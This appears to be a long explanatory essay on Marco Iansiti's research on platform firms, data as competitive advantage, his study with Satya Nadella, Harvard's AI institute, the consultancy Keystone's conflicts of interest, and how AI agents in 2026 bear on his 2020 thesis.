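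### Harms and duties

The book's ethics chapter covers five kinds of harm: amplification, bias, poor security, loss of control over platforms, and inequality. Amplification occurs because an algorithm rewarded for clicks will show people whatever keeps them clicking. If anti-vaccination posts keep some users clicking, the algorithm can find those users and show them more of these posts, even though nobody at the company intended it.

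Bias can enter through the data. Amazon found that an experimental system for screening job applicants marked women down, because it had learned mainly from the résumés of men. Experts can also label data incorrectly. In research at Lakhani's Harvard laboratory, dentists and oral surgeons missed about half of the dental disease in X-rays, and an algorithm trained on their judgements would miss it as well.

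Iansiti and Lakhani's security example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that lost the personal data of 147.9 million people in 2017. Their example of lost control is Facebook, where 270,000 people installed a personality app that also collected data about their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on more than 50 million people this way. Their example of inequality is Spotify, which objected to Apple's 30 per cent fee on purchases inside iPhone apps while Apple ran a competing music service.

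Iansiti and Lakhani placed the most responsibility on the leaders of hub firms, and repeated the keystone argument that looking after the network is also in the firm's long-term interest. They supported a proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat such companies as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, the companies would promise not to use people's information against them. In return, federal law would replace many state and local rules. Iansiti and Lakhani wanted harmful conduct regulated, but they opposed breaking up dominant firms because network effects would make one of the pieces dominant again.

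Appealing to a firm's self-interest works best when the people it harms can leave. Equifax's customers were mainly lenders and other businesses, while the people whose data it lost had never chosen to deal with it and could not easily withdraw. The company waited more than a month to tell them. A legal duty would help in such cases, but a duty owed to users would not protect a merchant on Amazon, whose complaint is about competition.

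The argument against break-ups also covers fewer cases than it seems to. It applies to dividing one social network into two similar ones, but not to separating Amazon's marketplace from the part of Amazon that sells its own goods, which would remove a conflict of interest without creating two rival marketplaces. Iansiti and Lakhani themselves cited research by Zhu and Qihong Liu, covering more than 150,000 products, that supported merchants' complaints about Amazon entering their most attractive product lines.

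### How much protection data give

The case for regulating hub firms is stronger if their data shut rivals out. Iansiti and Lakhani distinguished the network effect from the learning effect, in which a product improves because data from its use make its predictions better. They wrote that years of search data had given Google an "unbeatable advantage" over Microsoft's Bing. But they also offered a rule of thumb that accuracy improves with the square root of the number of observations and then levels off, which suggests a more limited advantage.

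In statistics, the rule means that error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so quadrupling N halves the error. If the error is 1 per cent with 10,000 observations, it falls to 0.5 per cent with 40,000, a gain of half a percentage point. With 1 million observations the error is already 0.1 per cent, and quadrupling them lowers it to 0.05 per cent, a gain of a twentieth of a point. The second gain is a tenth the size of the first but takes 3 million additional observations, a hundred times as many.

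Real systems can improve much more slowly. The book reproduces a chart from Baidu's research arm in which the error of a word-prediction model falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.066. At that rate, four times the data reduces the error by about 9 per cent, and halving the error takes roughly 36,000 times the data. A firm with much more data than its rivals may therefore offer customers a product that is barely better.

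More data can still be valuable. A search engine may have billions of queries but only a handful about a rare disease, so more data can still substantially improve its answers to the hardest questions. In a driverless car, a final small reduction in error may make the product safe enough to sell. Iansiti and Lakhani added that a business can use many algorithms at once, so the gains from each may add up.

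In *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition* (2021), a Harvard Business School working paper, Iansiti put more weight on the limits of data as a competitive advantage. He criticised regulators for concentrating on how much data a company holds, and proposed looking at the data's quality, how fast their value rises with scale, whether they help with more than one task, and whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere. After applying this framework to Netflix, the driverless car company Waymo and online advertising, he concluded that an incumbent's data do not necessarily lock competitors out.

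The Netflix case is persuasive. Disney+ passed 100 million subscribers in March 2021, sixteen months after its launch, although Netflix had been collecting streaming data since 2007. Disney had films and characters that people wanted, which viewing data could not have supplied. But the general conclusion fits poorly with the "unbeatable" lead that Iansiti had attributed to Google a year before. The conclusion also suited large technology companies facing antitrust cases. In *New Research Establishes First Data Value Framework*, Rohit Chatterjee promoted the paper as useful in competition, tax and intellectual property law. Chatterjee was a partner at Keystone, which sells advice in such disputes.

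Data also lose value as they age. For *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Iansiti and several co-authors trained a model to predict the next word using text from different periods. They found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text was only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. So a company can't rely on old data indefinitely, although one with many users will collect new data faster than its rivals.

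The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright reached a similar view in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), arguing that executives usually overestimate how well data protect a firm from competitors. The protection is strong only if the data add a lot to the product's value, keep adding to it for a long time and stay relevant, and if competitors can't buy the data or copy the resulting improvements. A smart thermostat fails this test because it needs only a few days to learn a household's habits. Iansiti and Lakhani had praised Google's Nest thermostat for this speed, but a competitor's thermostat can learn just as quickly.

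Hagiu and Wright also asked who benefits from each user's data. If a music service uses a listener's data to improve the service only for that listener, the listener has a reason to stay, because a new service would have to start learning again. If data from one user improve the product for everyone, new customers have a reason to choose the company with the most users, and learning begins to work like a network effect. Driverless cars are closer to this second case, since one car can benefit from data about a hazard that another car encountered. On this evidence, the cycle of more data and better service is an advantage in some businesses, but it doesn't by itself protect a leader from competitors.

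### The study with Satya Nadella

Older companies often have plenty of data but get little from them. The drug company Novartis hired data scientists and bought modern data systems, but managers in sales, finance and its supply chain made little use of either, and the scientists knew too little about what those managers needed. Novartis made progress when it paired the scientists with these managers and trained employees outside the technical departments. Iansiti had found much the same problem in the 1990s at companies where capable specialists developed technologies that nobody was responsible for fitting together.

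*Democratizing Transformation* (2022), an article Iansiti wrote with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, opens with the case of Novartis. Iansiti and Nadella studied 150 companies in industries including manufacturing, health care, consumer products and finance, and ranked them by "tech intensity", the extent to which employees use technology to innovate and get business results. The ranking drew on employees' skills, the technology itself, and the architecture, which covers how the company organises its data and teams.

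Between 2016 and 2019, revenue at the top quarter of companies by tech intensity grew more than twice as fast as at the bottom quarter (14.9 per cent against 7.1 per cent on one measure, and 9.1 per cent against 4.4 per cent on another). Tech intensity was also associated with higher productivity and profits. The relative size of a company's technology budget did not explain the results. One financial company had one of the largest budgets in its industry, but it kept its specialists in a separate department and saw little benefit.

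Some of the gap in growth may come from differences between industries. Aerospace and health care companies scored well on average and makers of packaged consumer goods scored badly, so comparing the top and bottom quarters partly compares those industries. Growth could also increase tech intensity, since a company with rising sales can more easily afford training and new systems. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Microsoft, which sells this kind of technology, said that Nadella, Iansiti and Keystone had developed the framework together.

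Iansiti and Nadella claimed evidence that using more technology made companies grow faster, based on a technique called instrumental variables. The technique requires an instrument, which is something that changes how much technology a company uses but has no other connection with its growth. Suppose a supplier had opened data centres in some regions years before others, for reasons unrelated to local business. If companies in the early regions used more technology and also grew faster, the technology would be a plausible cause. The reasoning would fail if the supplier had started with the regions where business was already booming. The validity of the result therefore depends on the choice of instrument, and Iansiti and Nadella did not name theirs.

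## Harvard's AI institute, Keystone and Iansiti's public views, 2022 to 2026

In the spring of 2022, as Iansiti and Nadella's article came out, a group of Harvard Business School professors started a research institute on much the same subject, how companies can get more from data and AI. First called the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, or D^3, it is now the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Iansiti had led an earlier programme at the school, the Digital Initiative, but his co-author Karim Lakhani speaks for the institute.

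### From the Digital Initiative to the HBS AI Institute

The Digital Initiative brought together professors who studied and taught digital business. Iansiti and Lakhani's MBA course, Digital Innovation and Transformation, reflected its aims and covered both new businesses such as 3-D printing and established ones such as Facebook. The initiative also held conferences, including a summit in March 2015 where Sunil Gupta, a professor at the school, asked who could remember any mobile advertisement from the past month. Nobody raised a hand. The HBS AI Institute's *Insights* still carries the story among its own articles, a sign of continuity between the two organisations.

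Iansiti's posts at Harvard are hard to date. Harvard University's *Marco Iansiti*, an undated biography, lists him as head of both the Digital Initiative and the Technology and Operations Management Unit, one of the school's academic departments. Competition Policy International's *Marco Iansiti*, another old biography, lists him as codirector of the initiative and of the "Laboratory for Information Science at Harvard", probably a mistake for the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard, where Lakhani works. The Org's *Marco Iansiti*, a business directory entry, also calls him faculty chair for technology and transformation, a title that isn't in Harvard's biography.

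None of these titles is a post at the new institute. When the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2024) announced its first corporate partners, it named Lakhani and Vladimir Jacimovic, an executive fellow at the business school, as its co-founders. HBS AI Institute's *People* lists Lakhani as founding chair. HBS AI Institute's *AI Won't Replace Humans* calls him "co-chair" without naming the other chair. That could be Iansiti, since he and Lakhani have written so much together, but this is only a guess.

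The date the institute changed its name is also uncertain, because its staff have edited the new name into older posts, including one about a December 2024 conference. Keystone used the new name in May 2026, so the change had happened by then.

### Research with corporate partners

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard planned from the start to work closely with business. Its "Accelerator" would help companies through major changes and find research projects while doing so, and its "Startup Foundry" would launch new companies and commercialise AI. The foundry opened in November 2023. Its first group included TeamBirth, which had begun as a programme at the health research centre Ariadne Labs.

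On 7 May 2024 the institute announced multi-year partnerships with the bank JPMorgan Chase and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and made Microsoft its first research partner. Researchers from the institute and Microsoft would work with a group of companies to find good uses for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and new operating models for it. The institute promised JPMorgan Chase and BCG research on digital transformation and help with their "aggressive AI strategies" and competitiveness. The announcement gave no financial terms.

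Lakhani had already used this kind of access at BCG. In 2023 he, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, some of them at BCG, ran an experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants, giving a random selection of them access to the AI model GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher. On a business problem chosen because the model handled it badly, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than Iansiti and Nadella's comparison of companies. BCG's involvement didn't stop the researchers from publishing the second result, which was awkward for anyone selling AI advice.

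The programme that the HBS AI Institute and Microsoft announced on 18 November 2025 is less reassuring. Professors were to study how people work with AI at 14 organisations, including Eli Lilly, EY and Nestlé, publish "evidence-based blueprints" and run workshops to help executives turn their businesses into "Frontier Firms". That is Microsoft's term for companies organised around people working with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and Microsoft sells the software for this. The programme rests partly on the assumption that companies should become Frontier Firms, although its findings could still be sound.

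### Keystone in 2026

Keystone, the consultancy Iansiti co-founded in 2003, now advises technology companies, other businesses, law firms and governments. Much of its work concerns competition and regulation. A timeline on its website covers disputes such as Epic Games' cases against Google over app stores and the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, but mostly doesn't specify Keystone's role. Keystone says it is working on several matters involving generative AI. It has opened a Sydney office with about a dozen employees and plans to roughly triple that number within two years.

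In February 2026, Keystone's website still had a biography calling Iansiti chairman, probably because nobody had updated it. Jeff Marowits is now chief executive, and the staff page also lists Greg Richards as a co-founder.

On 28 May 2026 Keystone (2026) appointed Jen Stave to lead its Global Strategic Advisory practice and a service called AI Navigator, working closely with Iansiti. Stave had run AI and data science projects at Wells Fargo before becoming the first director of Harvard's institute. Through AI Navigator, Keystone offers to help companies build the skills, technical systems and oversight rules they need to carry out their ideas for AI across the business. Stave said most organizations "aren't struggling to identify opportunities" but have trouble carrying them out at scale. Iansiti and Nadella described the same problem at Novartis in their article.

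### How independent is the research?

Iansiti studies and advises large technology companies. Keystone's biography of him says he has worked with its staff to advise Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, among other companies. It also lists him as a board member of the technology companies ModuleQ, Flowcode and WorkFusion. The agency Stern Strategy Group offers him to companies as a speaker and adviser.

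His consulting helps his research a good deal. Few outsiders would have seen Sinofsky's internal posts on Windows 7 or Microsoft's database of partners. A consultant also sees projects that may never appear in annual reports, and learns how they went wrong while the people involved still remember why.

But access can bias research even when the researcher is honest. Companies that agree to be studied are probably prouder of their results than those that refuse. Harvard Business School also normally requires a company's approval before publishing a teaching case based on interviews inside it, so cases may omit the most embarrassing details. And an adviser may come to see a problem as clients do. The 2021 working paper, in which Iansiti argued that large stores of data don't necessarily lock out competitors, is the clearest example of a conclusion that would please Keystone's clients.

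That doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Hagiu and Wright had reached a similar view separately, and it is a standard statistical result that each additional observation adds less value. Iansiti also hasn't always sided with large companies. He testified for the government against Oracle. But the commercial versions of his ideas tend to be bolder than the research. Stern Strategy Group's page about him claims that in AI-based business models the value of scale "never stops climbing". His own paper described conditions under which the value of more data stops climbing, and Ant's lending ran into a limit on capital.

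Harvard's general rules allow professors about one day a week for outside work and require them to report financial interests related to their research. Iansiti's main connections are public, and the byline of his article with Nadella gives Nadella's job. But readers can't tell from a list of clients which of them was paying Keystone when Iansiti wrote a particular paper, or whether that client had a case before a regulator at the time. Those details would matter most for the work on data and competition.

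The institute has a similar problem. It describes its team as "unbiased", and Harvard professors review its research. They can catch a bad statistical method, but they are less likely to notice a question that nobody asked because it didn't interest the corporate partners. Stave, who built the institute's relationships with companies, now sells advice to similar companies at Keystone. Experts often move between universities and consultancies, and the move doesn't show that anything improper happened.

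### Iansiti's stated views

Most of Iansiti's public views on AI date from before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They include the arguments he and Lakhani made in 2017 and 2020 about the duties of hub firms, his 2021 criticism of how regulators judge a company's data, and the case he and Nadella made in 2022 for training employees in non-technical departments.

Later publications have mainly repeated these views. A 2025 collection of Harvard Business Review articles on data strategy, listed by Apple Books, includes Iansiti's article with Nadella. The article predates generative AI and agents, so its reprinting doesn't show what he thinks of them. Keystone's claims for AI Navigator are the firm's and not clearly his own.

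Lakhani has been much more outspoken. In a 2023 interview he predicted that AI won't replace humans, but that humans with AI will replace humans without it. He also urged companies to train all their employees in AI. Iansiti may well agree, since he wrote something similar with Nadella, but the slogan is Lakhani's. It leaves out the possibility that one person with AI could replace several others who also have it.

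Iansiti appears to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. His work on business is no basis for guessing his position on either.

### The 2020 thesis and the agents of 2026

In *Competing in the Age of AI*, Iansiti and Lakhani argued that narrow AI, built for one task at a time, is enough to transform a firm. MYbank's lending supports their argument. The drug company Moderna, which they studied early in the pandemic, also supports it, with some qualifications. Stern Strategy Group credits Moderna's "AI-first model" with a Covid-19 vaccine candidate in 41 days, 90 per cent less time than for SARS and MERS. Moderna's software helped, but so did years of public research on related viruses and the design of mRNA vaccines, which lets a manufacturer switch targets by changing a genetic sequence. The vaccine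 then needed most of a year of trials and review before US regulators authorised it.

The AI of late 2026 is much more general. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their ability by a "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It reported horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on hard tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

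This is consistent with the claim that narrow AI is enough, because firms have already been transformed without agents, but it changes what the AI factory needs from people. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so its results concern software design, which the book left to employees. Agents can also make the data pipeline cheaper to build. A hotel chain with records scattered across several systems could have an agent write much of the code to link them, though someone would still have to decide which employees and programs can access the combined records.

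The effect on the economy is much harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. An economy-wide average can hide large gains at a few firms, and many things besides AI affect productivity. Still, growth this low would be surprising if agents had already transformed most companies.

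Low adoption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) write that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. They noted that its effect on job quality remained largely unclear, and studied more than twenty companies to ask how generative AI could lead to better jobs. In *AI Value Creation*, Woerner, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) compare AI with earlier technologies such as cloud computing, which also spread widely without creating value for every company that adopted them.

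Reliability is probably part of the reason. If an agent handles an insurance claim in ten steps, gets each one right 95 per cent of the time and makes independent errors, it gets the whole claim right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the insurer adds a test after each step that catches and corrects nine errors in ten, each step comes out right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the whole claim about 95 per cent. The agent is the same, so the improvement comes from the operating model. This supports Iansiti and Lakhani's argument, and it applies at least as much to general agents as to the narrow algorithms they had in mind.

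Other business researchers have come to similar conclusions. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), AI tools have become much easier to build, and a firm's advantage in innovation depends less on how sophisticated its model is. The paper finds it harder to decide who may configure an AI system, who interprets its output and who answers for the resulting decision. It recommends, for example, that the team that studies consumers should help to build the AI tools it uses, but warns that a firm that leaves the job entirely to such teams ends up with tools that nobody can maintain.

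The paper also cites Goldberg and Puranam's argument that whether AI displaces people depends partly on whether others think it appropriate to delegate the task. A patient might accept an AI's reading of an X-ray but want a doctor to deliver bad news, even if the AI could do it well. *Competing in the Age of AI* had little room for this kind of limit because its main examples were services that customers were happy to get from a machine.

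The book's account of competitive advantage needs more revision. It predicted that firms would pull ahead by training algorithms on their own data, but rivals can now rent the same general model. MIT Sloan's *5 things to know about how companies can create value from AI* still lists data among the sources of advantage, along with trust, expertise and the redesign of work. That seems right for data a rival can't get, such as a manufacturer's records of its own machine failures. It is less convincing for ordinary customer emails, which a general model can answer reasonably well without years of one company's examples.

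Agents may also weaken some network effects. In MIT Sloan's *How to shape platform strategy for humans and AI agents*, Pierre Azoulay and John Horton argue that platforms need to rethink their design, governance and use of data as agents join. A passenger may tire of comparing three ride apps, but an agent can check all three every time, and a small newcomer as well. The passenger's loyalty to the largest app would then matter less. But the company that supplies the agent would see every request and could decide which apps to check first. That would make it a hub firm in Iansiti and Lakhani's sense.
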